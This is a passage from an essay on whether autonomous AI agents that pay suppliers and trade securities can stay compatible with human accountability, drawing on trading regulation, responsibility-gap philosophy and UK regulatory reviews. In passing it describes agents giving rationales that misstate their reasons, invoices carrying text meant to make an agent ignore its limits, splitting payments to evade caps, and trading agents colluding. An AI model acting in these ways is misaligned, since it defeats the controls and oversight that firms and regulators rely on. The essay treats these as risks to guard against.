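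The history of clerks does not establish that premise. If an auditor asks the furniture maker's CFO about an odd payment today, the CFO can ask the clerk, who may explain that the supplier rang about a new bank account and sounded genuine. The CFO designed the system, but the clerk decided on this payment and can give reasons for it. Without the clerk, the CFO has to answer from the design and the records alone.

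A company can name a manager as responsible for a payment, and a regulator can penalise her, even if nobody understands the payment. But to answer for it, she has to give reasons. If the payment software follows a fixed rule, she can fully explain why it paid: the invoice came from a known supplier, was below £25,000 and differed from the delivery by less than 5 per cent. If an agent with the same limits could also have waited until the due date or disputed the bill, the limits explain why it was able to pay but not why it chose to pay at once.

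The best test of premise 3 is therefore a field where machines make choices without a person approving each one, and someone still answers for the results. Securities trading has worked this way for decades.

### The American market access rule

In algorithmic trading, a program decides at least some details of an order, such as its timing, price or size. The SEC release *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010), which introduced the market access rule, warned that programs could place more than 1,000 orders a second. If a malfunctioning program kept sending orders for 300 shares at $20 a share, a two-minute delay in noticing could put 120,000 orders worth $720 million into the market.

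Some brokers also let customers trade under the broker's identification code without any checks on the orders, a practice called "naked" access. A broker might not know what its customers were trading in its name, even though it was legally responsible for every trade.

The SEC responded with Rule 15c3-5, which requires automatic limits on orders before they reach the exchange, rather than human review of each one, and makes people responsible for those limits. The broker's systems must reject an order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders that look like mistakes because the price or size is out of range or because they duplicate earlier orders.

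The broker must keep these limits under its "direct and exclusive control", so it can't just accept a customer's assurance that it has its own checks. The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* has a narrow exception. A broker may hand specific regulatory checks, though not the financial limits, to a customer that is also a registered broker and knows the ultimate client better. The broker handing over the checks must first review that customer thoroughly and sign a written contract with it, and remains responsible afterwards.

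Every year the broker must review how well its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. Some commenters on the proposal wanted the chief risk officer, the chief compliance officer or an outside firm to sign instead. The SEC refused because it considered it critical that the most senior management have this responsibility. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a page of guidance for brokers, describes periodic testing of the controls as the basis for the certificate. FINRA also requires the people mainly responsible for designing trading algorithms to register with it, so it supervises the designers as well as the traders.

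Like a CFO under Sarbanes-Oxley, the chief executive answers for the system and does not certify individual trades, so the rule puts premise 3 into law. The rule cannot guarantee that the controls are good, as Knight Capital's losses in 2012 showed, but it leaves little doubt about which firm is accountable when they fail.

### The European standard and its extension to AI

The EU's rules are more specific about what people must do. The main text is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), a technical standard usually called RTS 6 that adds detail to MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms.

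Before an algorithm goes live, the firm must test it in an environment separate from real trading, and a person designated by senior management must authorise its deployment. The firm must also limit the number of instruments the algorithm trades and venues it uses, the price, value and number of its orders, and the positions it builds. The firm must record who made and who approved each later material change to the software.

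Once the algorithm is running, automatic controls block orders with unusual prices or sizes. After a preset number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. The firm may override a block on an order only in exceptional circumstances, after risk staff have checked that trade and a designated person has authorised it.

The firm also needs a "kill functionality" that lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. To use this well, the firm must be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order.

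The trader in charge of the algorithm and risk staff who do not report to that trader must both monitor it in real time. Alerts must reach them within five seconds of the event. Once a year, the firm assesses its algorithms and its own compliance, and tests whether its systems can handle twice the highest volumes of the previous six months. The risk function writes a report on the assessment, internal audit reviews it if the firm has an internal audit function, and senior management approves it.

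In February, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which promotes consistent supervision across the EU, explained how this applies to AI in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). ESMA acknowledges that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, but it applies their existing provisions. Under the briefing, supervisors should check that firms cover AI in the annual self-assessment, and firms should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions.

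ESMA is also concerned that many small adjustments to a model could add up to a material change that nobody has tested. It recommends that firms consider retesting after they retrain a machine-learning component or replace an outside provider. A firm that buys its algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for compliance, and its contract should let it suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent.

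Human approval does not exempt a firm in European securities markets from any of this, including the need for tested limits. ESMA rejects the argument that firms are not engaged in algorithmic trading if a trader authorises orders before they go out, because a program still determined the price, quantity or timing.

### Straight-through processing

Straight-through processing is a more ordinary precedent. A payment goes from instruction to settlement without anyone retyping or approving it. When the furniture maker sends its payroll file to the bank, software checks the format, the account numbers and the available balance, and may compare names with sanctions lists. Payments that pass go out, and the rest wait for an employee to repair them. Banks track the share of payments that need no repair and try to raise it, because repairs are slow and expensive.

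Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs most wire transfers between businesses in the United States, the receiving bank can generally rely on the account number even if the name on the instruction belongs to someone else, as long as it does not know about the mismatch. The bank has no duty to check that the name and number match.

This precedent supports premise 3 only modestly. The furniture maker decided whom to pay and how much, and the bank's software carried out that decision with almost no discretion. An agent that decides whether an invoice is correct is more like a trading algorithm. Article 4A also deals mainly with who bears a loss, and it doesn't require anyone to explain the payment.

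### Where agents differ from trading algorithms

Ren and colleagues argue that existing regimes for trading algorithms and models rest on three assumptions, and that agents built on language models break all three. One assumption is that a validated version behaves the same way on the same inputs until a controlled change replaces it. This is doubtful for agents.

The argument that delegation leaves accountability intact also depends on the firm having the logic behind each decision in writing, where someone can inspect it. An agent instead supplies a written rationale, which can misstate why it acted.

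The regimes are also based on the assumption that a system carries only the firm's own book of positions from one decision to the next, and staff reconcile that book every day. But an agent can have its own memory. Suppose the furniture maker's agent reads in an email that a supplier now wants payment in 10 days instead of 30, and stores this as a fact. If the email was wrong, the company may pay early for months, even though each payment goes to the right supplier for the right amount and is within every limit.

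The work delegated to agents is also broader. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) contrasts earlier systems, which automated narrow rules or predictions, with agents that can take part in a whole workflow, from gathering information to acting on it. An instruction to buy 50,000 shares by four o'clock at no more than $20 leaves a program some choice about timing, but the goal is clear. An instruction to pay suppliers on time and resolve any discrepancies could mean many things. It leaves open, for example, whether the agent should risk annoying an important supplier over £480.

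Supporters of delegation can reply that clerks also interpret vague instructions, misremember emails and give unreliable reasons for what they did, and that finance chiefs have always answered for them. But an auditor can question a clerk, who could be disciplined or lose her job. Firms cannot discipline a trading algorithm, but its code and limits usually explain most of what it does. An agent has much of a clerk's discretion without her personal accountability, so neither precedent fully covers it.

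### Confining a payment agent

A better reply is to make the agent almost as narrow as a trading algorithm. The agent can interpret invoices and emails however it likes, provided that it can take only a few actions and that separate software checks each one before it takes effect. Most of the trading controls have an equivalent in supplier payments:

| Control on a trading algorithm | Possible equivalent for the furniture maker's payment agent |
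|---|---|
| Price collar | Block a payment that differs from the value of the goods delivered by more than 5 per cent |
| Maximum order value | Block any payment above £25,000 |
| Limit on the total of a divided order | Block payments to one supplier above £40,000 a week |
| Automatic stop after repeated executions | Stop after 200 payments in a day until a named employee restarts the agent |
| Restricted access | Pay only bank accounts on an approved list that the agent cannot edit |
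| Kill functionality | Let the controller cancel every payment that the bank has not yet sent |

These limits must be set in separate software that the agent has no permission to change. A limit written into the agent's instructions is weaker, because the agent has to interpret it, and a fraudulent invoice could contain text meant to make the agent ignore it. Similarly, ESMA does not count a block on human traders as "hard" if a trader or trading desk can override it, and traders must not be able to get around it by splitting a large order. The weekly limit in the table would likewise stop an agent from splitting a £60,000 payment into three payments of £20,000.

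The approved list would also stop the fraudster who changed a supplier's bank details, if the company required an employee to ring the supplier before adding the new account. Even if the agent accepted the email announcing the change as genuine, the payment would not go through.

Supplier payments are easier to control than trades in one respect, because they can usually wait. A trading algorithm may have only milliseconds to act, so a slow check can make it miss the trade, whereas an invoice is often not due for 30 days. The company could hold all of the agent's payments until three in the afternoon, run a second set of checks on the batch, and lose almost nothing. The delay is useful because many bank transfers are hard to reverse once sent, and a kill function can't retrieve the money.

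Limits on amounts help less with an agent that posts entries to the ledger. Suppose the furniture maker spends £18,000 on work on an industrial saw. If the work is a repair, the whole £18,000 is an expense this year. If it is an improvement that will last ten years, the company records an asset and charges £1,800 a year. An agent that wrongly treats a repair as an improvement overstates this year's profit by £16,200. The entry balances, the amount is genuine, and no price collar would block it. People also misclassify costs this way, sometimes on purpose. WorldCom's accountants inflated its profits by billions of dollars, largely by recording running costs as assets.

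A company can also limit this agent, for example by letting it use only a few ledger accounts for each supplier and having it send anything that might be an asset to an accountant. But each such rule moves a judgement from the agent to a person or a fixed formula. As the limits tighten, the trading precedent fits better and the company gains less from using an agent instead of ordinary software. The delegation argument is therefore strongest for routine payments, where the records show what the company owes, and weaker for entries that depend on judgement.

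Gong expects something like this compromise in financial markets in the near term. He thinks the most plausible outcome is "bounded autonomy", with agents working as supervised assistants, monitoring systems and constrained tools for carrying out decisions. His forecast comes from a largely theoretical paper, but it suggests that agents can be worth having without wide discretion.

### Who holds the view

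Financial regulators and software vendors both support parts of the delegation argument, but they support different parts.

Regulators mostly defend the conclusion that the same firm and the same people are accountable when agents do the work. The FCA writes on its website, "We do not plan to introduce extra regulations for AI." Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, told the Treasury Committee the same, according to *AI regulation in financial services turning principles into practice*, a briefing by the law firm BCLP. ESMA takes the same approach to AI in trading.

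None of them concludes that firms can relax their controls. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the FCA has also said agents need clear limits to protect consumers. Albu writes that the FCA's main concern is agents that go beyond providing information and begin to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale.

According to *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, the Mills Review also judged the existing rules sound and expects firms to move from checking models at deployment towards monitoring them live. The review says that "capable models still require controls", along with human oversight as firms delegate more.

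Vendors make a different claim, closer to premise 4. Airwallex promises operations that run themselves, which is a claim about how well the product works and how little attention it needs. No regulator's statement about responsibility supports that claim. The FCA can hold a senior manager responsible for an agent whether or not she can supervise it.

The trading precedent also gives vendors only limited support. European firms can let a program trade all day without approving each order, but only while the trader in charge and independent risk staff monitor it in real time. A controller who reads a weekly report on her payment agent supervises it far less closely. Payments may not need such close monitoring, since they are slower and easier to check in advance, but a vendor who makes that argument is relying on the design of the agent's limits and would have to show that they work.

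## The case that people cannot answer for what they do not control

Opponents of full autonomy argue that people are ordinarily responsible for what they control and could have foreseen. They say a finance chief who hands payments to an agent gives up much of that control and foresight, because the agent chooses its own steps and runs on a model that her company did not build and that the supplier can change without asking her. They conclude that designing and monitoring the system does not make her accountable for everything it does, and that she is accountable in form only.

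### Matthias's responsibility gap

The philosophical version of the argument goes back to *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which starts from two conditions a person must meet before others can justly hold her responsible. She must know the facts surrounding her action and be able to choose freely among alternatives in light of those facts.

With ordinary machines, these conditions show whom to hold responsible. The manufacturer specifies in an operating manual what the machine will do, so an operator who follows the manual can predict the results and is responsible for them. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, a man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire unless the candle exploded, in which case the candle maker is.

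Machines that learn while they operate don't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that adapts to the traffic in the building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. Nobody programmed the lift to do this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible, since nobody had enough control over the lift. He calls such cases the responsibility gap.

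Human supervision does not always close the responsibility gap. Sometimes the machine has better information than its supervisor or works too fast to follow, and sometimes supervision costs too much. Matthias discusses software that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available, and points out that if an expert could check every such machine, nobody would need the machine. Accounts payable is similar, because a company that paid clerks to recheck every invoice would save little by using an agent.

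Unlike the lift, a payment agent usually runs on a language model that stays fixed until the developer releases a new version. But the agent makes a new plan for each invoice and may act on information it stored months ago, so the controller may find it just as hard to predict as the lift.

If tests show that the agent handles 99.7 per cent of invoices correctly, the controller can predict that about 30 in every 10,000 will be wrong, but not which 30. Matthias argues that a statistical fact like this is no guarantee against errors and so is "not a useful answer to the responsibility question". That seems too strict for a company's accounts, which a CFO can vouch for if she knows how often the agent errs and by how much. But if a self-employed carpenter's invoice is among the 30, the error rate doesn't explain why the company failed to pay him.

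Matthias also treats moral responsibility and legal liability together. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes this as a common conflation. The company still owes the carpenter his money, so the gap could mean at most that nobody deserves blame for the mistake.

### The legal version

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to regulated firms. Regulators assume that a firm and its staff know the risks of their work and can control them, and hold them responsible on that basis. The user of an agent sets only the goal ("goal autonomy"), while the agent decides how to reach it ("solution autonomy") and may bring in other agents.

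The knowledge she would need is also spread across the companies that develop, adapt and use the model. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how a furniture maker will use it. The firm that adapts the model for accounts payable is often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. The furniture maker knows its suppliers but may not know about failures the developer has already seen, because companies keep such information confidential. Some risks appear only when all the parts run together, so nobody knows about them in advance.

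One answer is that firms have always been responsible for their employees and machines. Reed and colleagues reply that this responsibility is not absolute and depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions the firm took. They accept that regulators can still hold firms responsible for their agents. But they doubt the usual justification, that people in the firm can foresee and control the risks, and expect it to become "increasingly unworkable".

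However, a controller who can't predict what an agent will do can often know this in advance and decide not to use it. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling unpredictable lifts without a proper warning. He also claims that society can't do without learning machines, because simpler ones can't handle tasks like planetary exploration or traffic control. This is harder to believe when the task is paying for drawer runners. The furniture maker could keep its clerks, so its managers have to answer at least for choosing the agent.

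### Many hands and inevitable bugs

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified a different obstacle, which she called the problem of many hands, in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, describes four levels of the problem. No single person in a software company makes all the development decisions. Separate groups of engineers write different parts of the product. The product depends on other people's software, and the hardware can fail.

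Suppose the furniture maker's agent pays a £9,000 invoice twice. The developer had released a model that reads dates differently, the accounting software vendor had renamed a field, and a consultant had written ambiguous instructions. The controller had set the duplicate check to compare only invoice numbers, and the supplier had sent the second copy under a new number. Each party contributed to the error and can plausibly blame the others.

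Models that one company trains for many others to use worsen the problem of many hands, because the model a vendor builds into its product is itself the work of many people. But Cooper and colleagues call tracing the resulting harms "an addressable technical challenge, not an insurmountable epistemological barrier". Unlike in Matthias's responsibility gap, where nobody is at fault, several people may be at fault here, and the difficulty is finding them. Version records and contracts that require notice of changes would make them easier to find, so the problem makes accountability harder in practice but not impossible.

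Nissenbaum also gives a reason to distrust Matthias's argument. She listed the habit of treating "bugs" as inevitable as a barrier to accountability, because it lets developers present negligence as bad luck. Matthias reasons similarly when he infers that nobody is at fault because learning machines unavoidably make errors. Cooper and colleagues concede that some errors in statistical systems are unavoidable, which makes the excuse more believable than it was in 1996. A vendor that promises 94 per cent accuracy can describe any single mistake as one of the expected 6 per cent, even if its engineers' carelessness caused it.

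### Blame and the nearest operator

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when the cause of a failure is unclear, people often blame the human operator closest to it, even if that person had little control. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

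One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators received much of the blame, although a light on their control panel suggested that a valve was closed when it was stuck open. Another is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions where they had little practice. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors. Elish chose a few famous accidents, so her work shows that people can be blamed for failures they had little control over, but not how often this happens.

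In an automated finance department, the nearest operator is probably the clerk who handles exceptions. If the agent sends her 80 doubtful invoices a day and she clears one that turns out to be fraudulent, the record will contain her name, but it may not show who decided that one clerk could check 80 a day.

The Senior Managers Regime should protect the clerk, because it makes an executive answer for the whole area. But the executive can end up in a similar position. In *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?*, Finn, Stringer and Nakvi, writing for PA Consulting, describe how this could happen. Agents take thousands of decisions, and managers receive reports that obscure the exceptions. When customers suffer harm, the firm can name an accountable executive "on paper", but can't show what she knew, what she challenged or why her oversight was reasonable. They believe the regime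 can stay as it is if firms collect better evidence. Consultancies sell help with collecting it, but the failure they describe is still plausible.

The reasonable steps test gives such an executive some protection, because the regulator has to prove that she failed to take those steps. If she had no realistic way to control the agent, she may escape a penalty, and then the regime has named someone without making her accountable for much. But the regulator could argue that she should not have deployed an agent she could not control.

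### Meaningful human control over a payment agent

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to say how much control is enough in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons. They set two conditions, which Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply to agents:

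- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would act differently if those reasons were different.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for it.

An agent can track narrow reasons and miss broader ones. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that manages a research-group leader's correspondence. Each time it declines a meeting, the decision is sensible on its own, but over a week it mostly turns away students who need supervision, against the leader's wishes, because they tend to ask at short notice.

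The furniture maker's agent could fail in the same way. Suppose the controller tells it to query any invoice with an error. Self-employed carpenters make more clerical errors than large suppliers, so the agent queries them more often and pays them later. Every query is reasonable, and no payment breaks a limit. But after three months the company is paying its smallest suppliers last, although its owners had promised to pay them first.

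Ordinary software that follows a fixed rule would have done the same. An agent whose instructions included the promise might have done better, so autonomy does not by itself prevent tracking. The controller has to tell the agent about the company's wider commitments and then check whether the agent's behaviour changes.

Tracing is harder to satisfy because it requires one person who knows enough about both the suppliers and the model. The controller knows the suppliers but doesn't understand the model, and the vendor's engineer who understands the software has never heard of the carpenters. The controller wouldn't need to know how the model works internally to meet the condition. If she had tried the agent on several hundred old invoices, some of them fraudulent, and had followed its work for a few months, she would probably know what it can do. If the vendor then replaced the model, she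 would have to test it again.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each payment, and a manager who approved them unread would help to meet neither.

### Replies from philosophers

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can accommodate new technology. Blame is only part of that practice, so after a misdirected payment people can still ask the controller to explain the error and insist that she or the vendor put it right. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* likewise argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a gap, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem.

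In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Peter Königs argues that believers in the gap have not made clear when it occurs or why anyone should worry about it. Plenty of accidents have no culprit. Matthias himself gives the example of a remotely controlled vehicle that falls into a hole on Mars during a sandstorm, and he accepts that society bears the cost of such losses through taxes and insurance. Insurance can cover some misdirected payments, just as it can cover a flooded warehouse.

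Johannes Himmelreich and Sebastian Köhler, in *Responsible AI Through Conceptual Engineering* (2022), regard the dispute as partly about what "responsible" should mean. They propose to settle it by asking what people need the concept for. In finance, holding people responsible has at least three uses: getting victims compensated, discouraging carelessness and helping a firm find out what went wrong. Compensation doesn't require a culprit, and a penalty for deploying a badly tested agent can discourage carelessness even if nobody could have predicted the particular error. But finding out what went wrong requires someone who can explain it. Tigard's reply has the same limit, because people can ask the controller for an explanation even if she has none.

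Another reply is that responsibility can come with a job. Suppose a new controller takes over an agent that her predecessor set up, and the next day it misdirects a payment. She isn't at fault, but the auditor will still question her, and she can't reply that the agent isn't her responsibility.

### Oversight arranged in advance

Baum and colleagues build a full account on this idea. They accept that a person can't review each of an agent's actions without losing the benefit of using it, so they propose that she control it beforehand by writing what they call a *normative agenda*. The controller's agenda would state the agent's purposes (pay correct invoices when they are due), the limits of its authority (pay only accounts on the approved list), the wider considerations it should respect (keep the promise to small suppliers) and when it must hand a case to a person (for example, when a supplier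 threatens to stop deliveries).

Afterwards she inspects what the agent did, looking for patterns as well as individual errors. She would find the late payments to the carpenters at this stage. She then adds the missing consideration to the agenda, and the cycle begins again.

If harm occurs anyway, she has "strict moral answerability", meaning she owes an explanation whether or not she was at fault. She can try to justify what happened, or admit that it was wrong and offer an excuse, such as that she couldn't reasonably have known about the problem. She becomes open to blame only if she can do neither. The provider of the system can be fully answerable too, if the software failed to follow a reasonable agenda. Baum and colleagues therefore expect many responsible parties and no responsibility gap.

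The philosopher David Shoemaker objects to answerability of this kind. He holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their own judgement, and only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, they had no such opportunity. Maximilian Kiener, one of Baum's co-authors, replies that they had an earlier opportunity. The controller could not have known that this payment would go wrong, but she knew that payments can go wrong and could have taken precautions when she wrote the agenda.

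This is a good answer to Matthias because it shows why the controller owes an explanation for a payment she never saw. But answerability, as used here, requires a person to be both able and obliged to give reasons. Baum and colleagues say that people who suffer harm remain entitled to an answer even if she can't reconstruct what the agent considered. In that case, she may have to answer that she doesn't know.

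Baum and colleagues set three requirements that the technology must meet to make real answers possible. People must be able to express the agenda as reasons that can outweigh one another, not only as a flat list of rules. The records must let a person compare the agent's behaviour with the agenda without reading a million entries. Changes to the agenda must take effect reliably and soon. They think that current systems don't meet these requirements in any substantial sense, and conclude that organisations should postpone high-risk uses until they do. They are referring to the EU AI Act's high-risk category, so this advice does not extend to paying suppliers.

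Baum and colleagues' account therefore defends only a demanding form of the observer role, in which the agent must return difficult cases to people, who must study its behaviour and keep correcting it. The account does not cover a department that runs itself while someone glances at a weekly total, and they warn that agendas and inspection records can turn into "oversight theatre". They also limit it to a single person supervising agents, leaving out cases where the principal is an institution or several people share the oversight. Most finance departments fall into one of these excluded cases, since the controller acts for a company, the board sets her policy and the IT department may have chosen the agent.

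### Incompatible, hollow or unfair

The law on closing the books and paying suppliers does not require that the controller deserve blame for each wrong payment. If it did, accountability would often be incompatible with full autonomy, because she may have set sensible limits and still been unlucky. A firm that blamed her anyway would be treating her unfairly, as Elish warns, and could continue to do so for years.

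The argument comes closest to proving incompatibility when someone is entitled to the reasons for a particular decision, an agent made that decision without a person, and nobody can find out why. A borrower who was refused a loan could be in this position. An employee can reconsider the application and give her own reasons for a new decision, which may be what the borrower cares about most, but she can't give the agent's reasons for the first one.

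Paying for drawer runners rarely creates the same difficulty. If the order, the delivery record and the invoice agree, an auditor can see that the company owed the money, whatever made the agent pay that night. The danger here is that the controller becomes accountable in name only, because she could learn how the agent behaves and doesn't, or because nobody along the supply chain tells her what has changed. Reed and colleagues' argument and the problem of many hands both support this weaker conclusion. A company can avoid this danger by giving her the time, records and authority to do the work.

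### Agents that react alike

Some harm may lie beyond the control of any single firm. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee wrote in the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) that recent incidents had illustrated how difficult it is to control both individual agents and "multi-agent dynamics", and that shared technologies and providers were tying financial firms more closely together. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Committee considered what could happen if many agents responded to similar information. The agents could move deposits and investments fast enough to leave banks and regulators less time to react, even if every agent was doing what its owner intended.

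Suppose 200 companies each keep £5 million at the same mid-sized bank, and their AI treasury agents all run on the same two or three models. When a rumour about the bank appears, each agent moves its company's money elsewhere, within its limits and for a sensible reason, and £1 billion leaves before the bank's managers have met. Each finance chief can explain and justify moving her company's £5 million, but none can answer for the run, because none could have caused or prevented it alone.

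Other officials have given similar warnings. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, said in June that agents "could amplify volatility in stress" if they all responded in the same way (The Business Times, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*, 2026). Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, was worried about traders who rely on a small group of models trained on overlapping data (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026). Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Committee, added that trading agents could collude (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

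These warnings are about the future, as the Committee considers the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited so far. Business Quarter also cites an October survey by the Bank and the FCA, in which 80 per cent of the firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people controlled. Some 46 per cent had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22 per cent had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy. The Bank is also studying the danger with the Bank for International Settlements, using simulated markets where AI agents manage portfolios.

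Human approval would not remove the problem. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California decided for themselves to withdraw $42 billion in one day, and no individual depositor was accountable for the run. Governments protect banks against runs mainly with deposit insurance and emergency lending, so the Bank's warning does not prove that full autonomy is incompatible with accountability. But it does describe a harm that no firm can prevent by supervising its own agents well. A finance chief might reasonably avoid a model that most other depositors at her bank also use, but she has no way of knowing which model that is, whereas a financial regulator can at least ask the firms it supervises.

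## The case for autonomy within limits set by people

Several financial supervisors lean towards letting agents act alone when an action is routine, small and easy to reverse, and having a person approve the rest. On this view, a controller can answer for payments she never saw, provided she limited in advance how much harm they could do.

### Which actions an agent may take alone

An action is routine if the company has seen enough similar ones to know how often the agent gets them right. It is small if the company could easily bear the cost of a mistake, and reversible if someone can undo the mistake before it does lasting harm. Paying £11,520 to a known supplier of drawer runners meets these conditions reasonably well, because a supplier that wants more orders will usually refund an overpayment. Borrowing £3 million to buy a second workshop meets none of them.

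Refusing a mortgage is harder to classify. A bank loses little by refusing one applicant, but the applicant may lose the house she wanted before an employee reconsiders her case. A firm that judges a decision's size and reversibility only by its own losses would let agents make decisions with large, permanent effects on other people.

The amount of money an action moves can also be a misleading measure of its risk. Changing a supplier's bank details moves no money and takes seconds to reverse, but every later payment goes to the new account. The company should judge the change by the payments that could follow it and have a person approve it.

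Mills makes a similar division for cyber security, where attacks may soon come too fast for people to respond. He expects that firms will need to know which decisions they can automate, which need a person's approval, and which need "active human judgement" because of their effect on operations or customers. Approval differs from judgement in that a manager can approve a £60,000 payment the agent has prepared, but an accountant deciding whether work on an industrial saw was a repair or an improvement has to work out the answer herself. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) describes an FCA review of advanced AI in cyber security, in which firms reported that human oversight remains critical even as AI automates more of the work.

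### The Mills Review's verdict

Mills makes the fullest British case for autonomy within limits set by people, drawing on 140 written submissions. No firm asked the FCA to change how the Senior Managers Regime holds people accountable, though many were still working out how to comply as they automate more. This is limited evidence that the regime works, since firms may simply prefer familiar rules, but it comes from an industry whose executives bear the personal risk.

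TheCityUK, which represents British financial and professional services firms, told the review that its members wanted to know how existing rules apply to specific uses of AI, especially where unregulated technology companies supply part of the system. Some members wanted the FCA to write non-binding examples, while others wanted it to clarify the rules only where someone had shown a clearly defined problem.

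Mills compares five sets of rules with the five roles a person can have. Besides the Senior Managers Regime, they are:

- the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers
- the operational resilience rules, which require firms to plan for disruption to important services
- the regulatory perimeter, which separates activities that need FCA authorisation from those that don't
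- the boundary between regulated advice, which is a personal recommendation, and general guidance.

| Rules | Operator, collaborator and consultant | Approver | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers Regime | Works well, though a consultant system may need people who challenge its output | Accountability stays clear, but oversight becomes harder | Accountability stays clear but is harder to exercise, and firms may struggle to prove meaningful human control |
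| Consumer Duty | Works well, with some questions about fair value once products are personalised | Firms find it harder to show that customers understood and consented | Constant decisions make outcomes hard to prove, and the existing consent model may be insufficient |
| Operational resilience | Dependence on a few providers already creates shared risk | One failure may disrupt several firms at once | Failures may spread quickly across firms and markets |
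| Regulatory perimeter | Strain begins once AI shapes how people compare products | Unregulated companies may influence consumers' decisions | The rules may miss the companies with most influence |
| Advice boundary | Clear until the AI makes personal recommendations | Continuous recommendations may resemble regulated advice | AI may manage people's money outside the advice rules |

The Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty work while people decide, come under strain when people only approve, and reach what Mills calls a "pressure point" when people observe. Operational resilience, by contrast, comes under strain even when AI is only a tool. If 50 banks rely on the same model provider and it fails, all 50 have a problem, and having managers approve each payment would not remove that risk.

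Mills's finding that accountability stays clear even in the observer role is consistent with his warning that autonomy could make it harder to identify who is responsible. Suppose a model provider's update makes a bank's agent refuse 300 good mortgage applicants. The bank's records name the executive in charge of lending, so it is clear that she must answer to the regulator. But she may not have known about the update, which was made by people at another company.

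Mills suggests this problem could ease because future models may be more predictable and less opaque, and because better tools for checking models before and after deployment could help managers take reasonable steps. Neither change helps an executive who has to decide this year. Mills also sees a benefit in keeping the regime as firms race to adopt AI. A firm might treat fines as a cost of growing quickly, but an executive who is personally accountable has a reason to object.

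An agent might make thousands of small decisions for a customer who consented once, and she might lose money before she noticed. Mills doubts that one-time consent is enough for an agent that keeps acting.

Mills's overall conclusion is "progressive adaptation, not wholesale replacement". Some current rules will need to change once systems move beyond the approver role. He thinks this direction is clear but the pace is uncertain.

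He doubts that full autonomy would suit the current rules or British public attitudes, a judgement he makes about retail finance. The review's consumer research gives it some support, since only one in five British adults was open to letting AI make decisions for them. But a customer's reluctance to let AI choose her pension is weak evidence of whether a furniture maker should let it pay a supplier for drawer runners.

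Mills is just as cautious about the regulator's own use of AI. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, he would have the FCA develop its AI to the consultant and approver levels but not the observer level. Human supervisors would still decide when to intervene in a firm.

### What Mills recommends

The third of the review's seven priority recommendations directly addresses autonomy. Mills advises the FCA to track how quickly firms move towards the approver and observer roles, and to explain how existing rules apply to them, including how a senior manager can show that she took reasonable steps. He also advises the FCA to expect better evidence from firms, use its supervisors' findings to decide when the rules must change, and speed up its policy work to keep pace with the technology.

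The part about evidence would change a firm's daily work most. Mills wants live monitoring, controls that detect when a system leaves its expected bounds, and managers who act on what the controls find. More than 20 frontier models came out between late 2025, when he began work, and July 2026, so yearly test results could soon be out of date.

The FCA can do all this under the existing framework. Mills says the FCA's expectations should be proportionate to a system's autonomy and risk, so an agent that moves money on its own would need stronger evidence than one that drafts payments for a manager. The recommendation leaves firms to choose any amount above which a person must approve a payment.

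### The FCA's examples of good and poor practice

*Report issued by the Mills Review*, from the law firm A&O Shearman, predicted that after the review the FCA would keep the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty unchanged but clarify how they apply to autonomous AI. In October the regulator said it was incorporating six of the review's seven recommendations into existing work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026).

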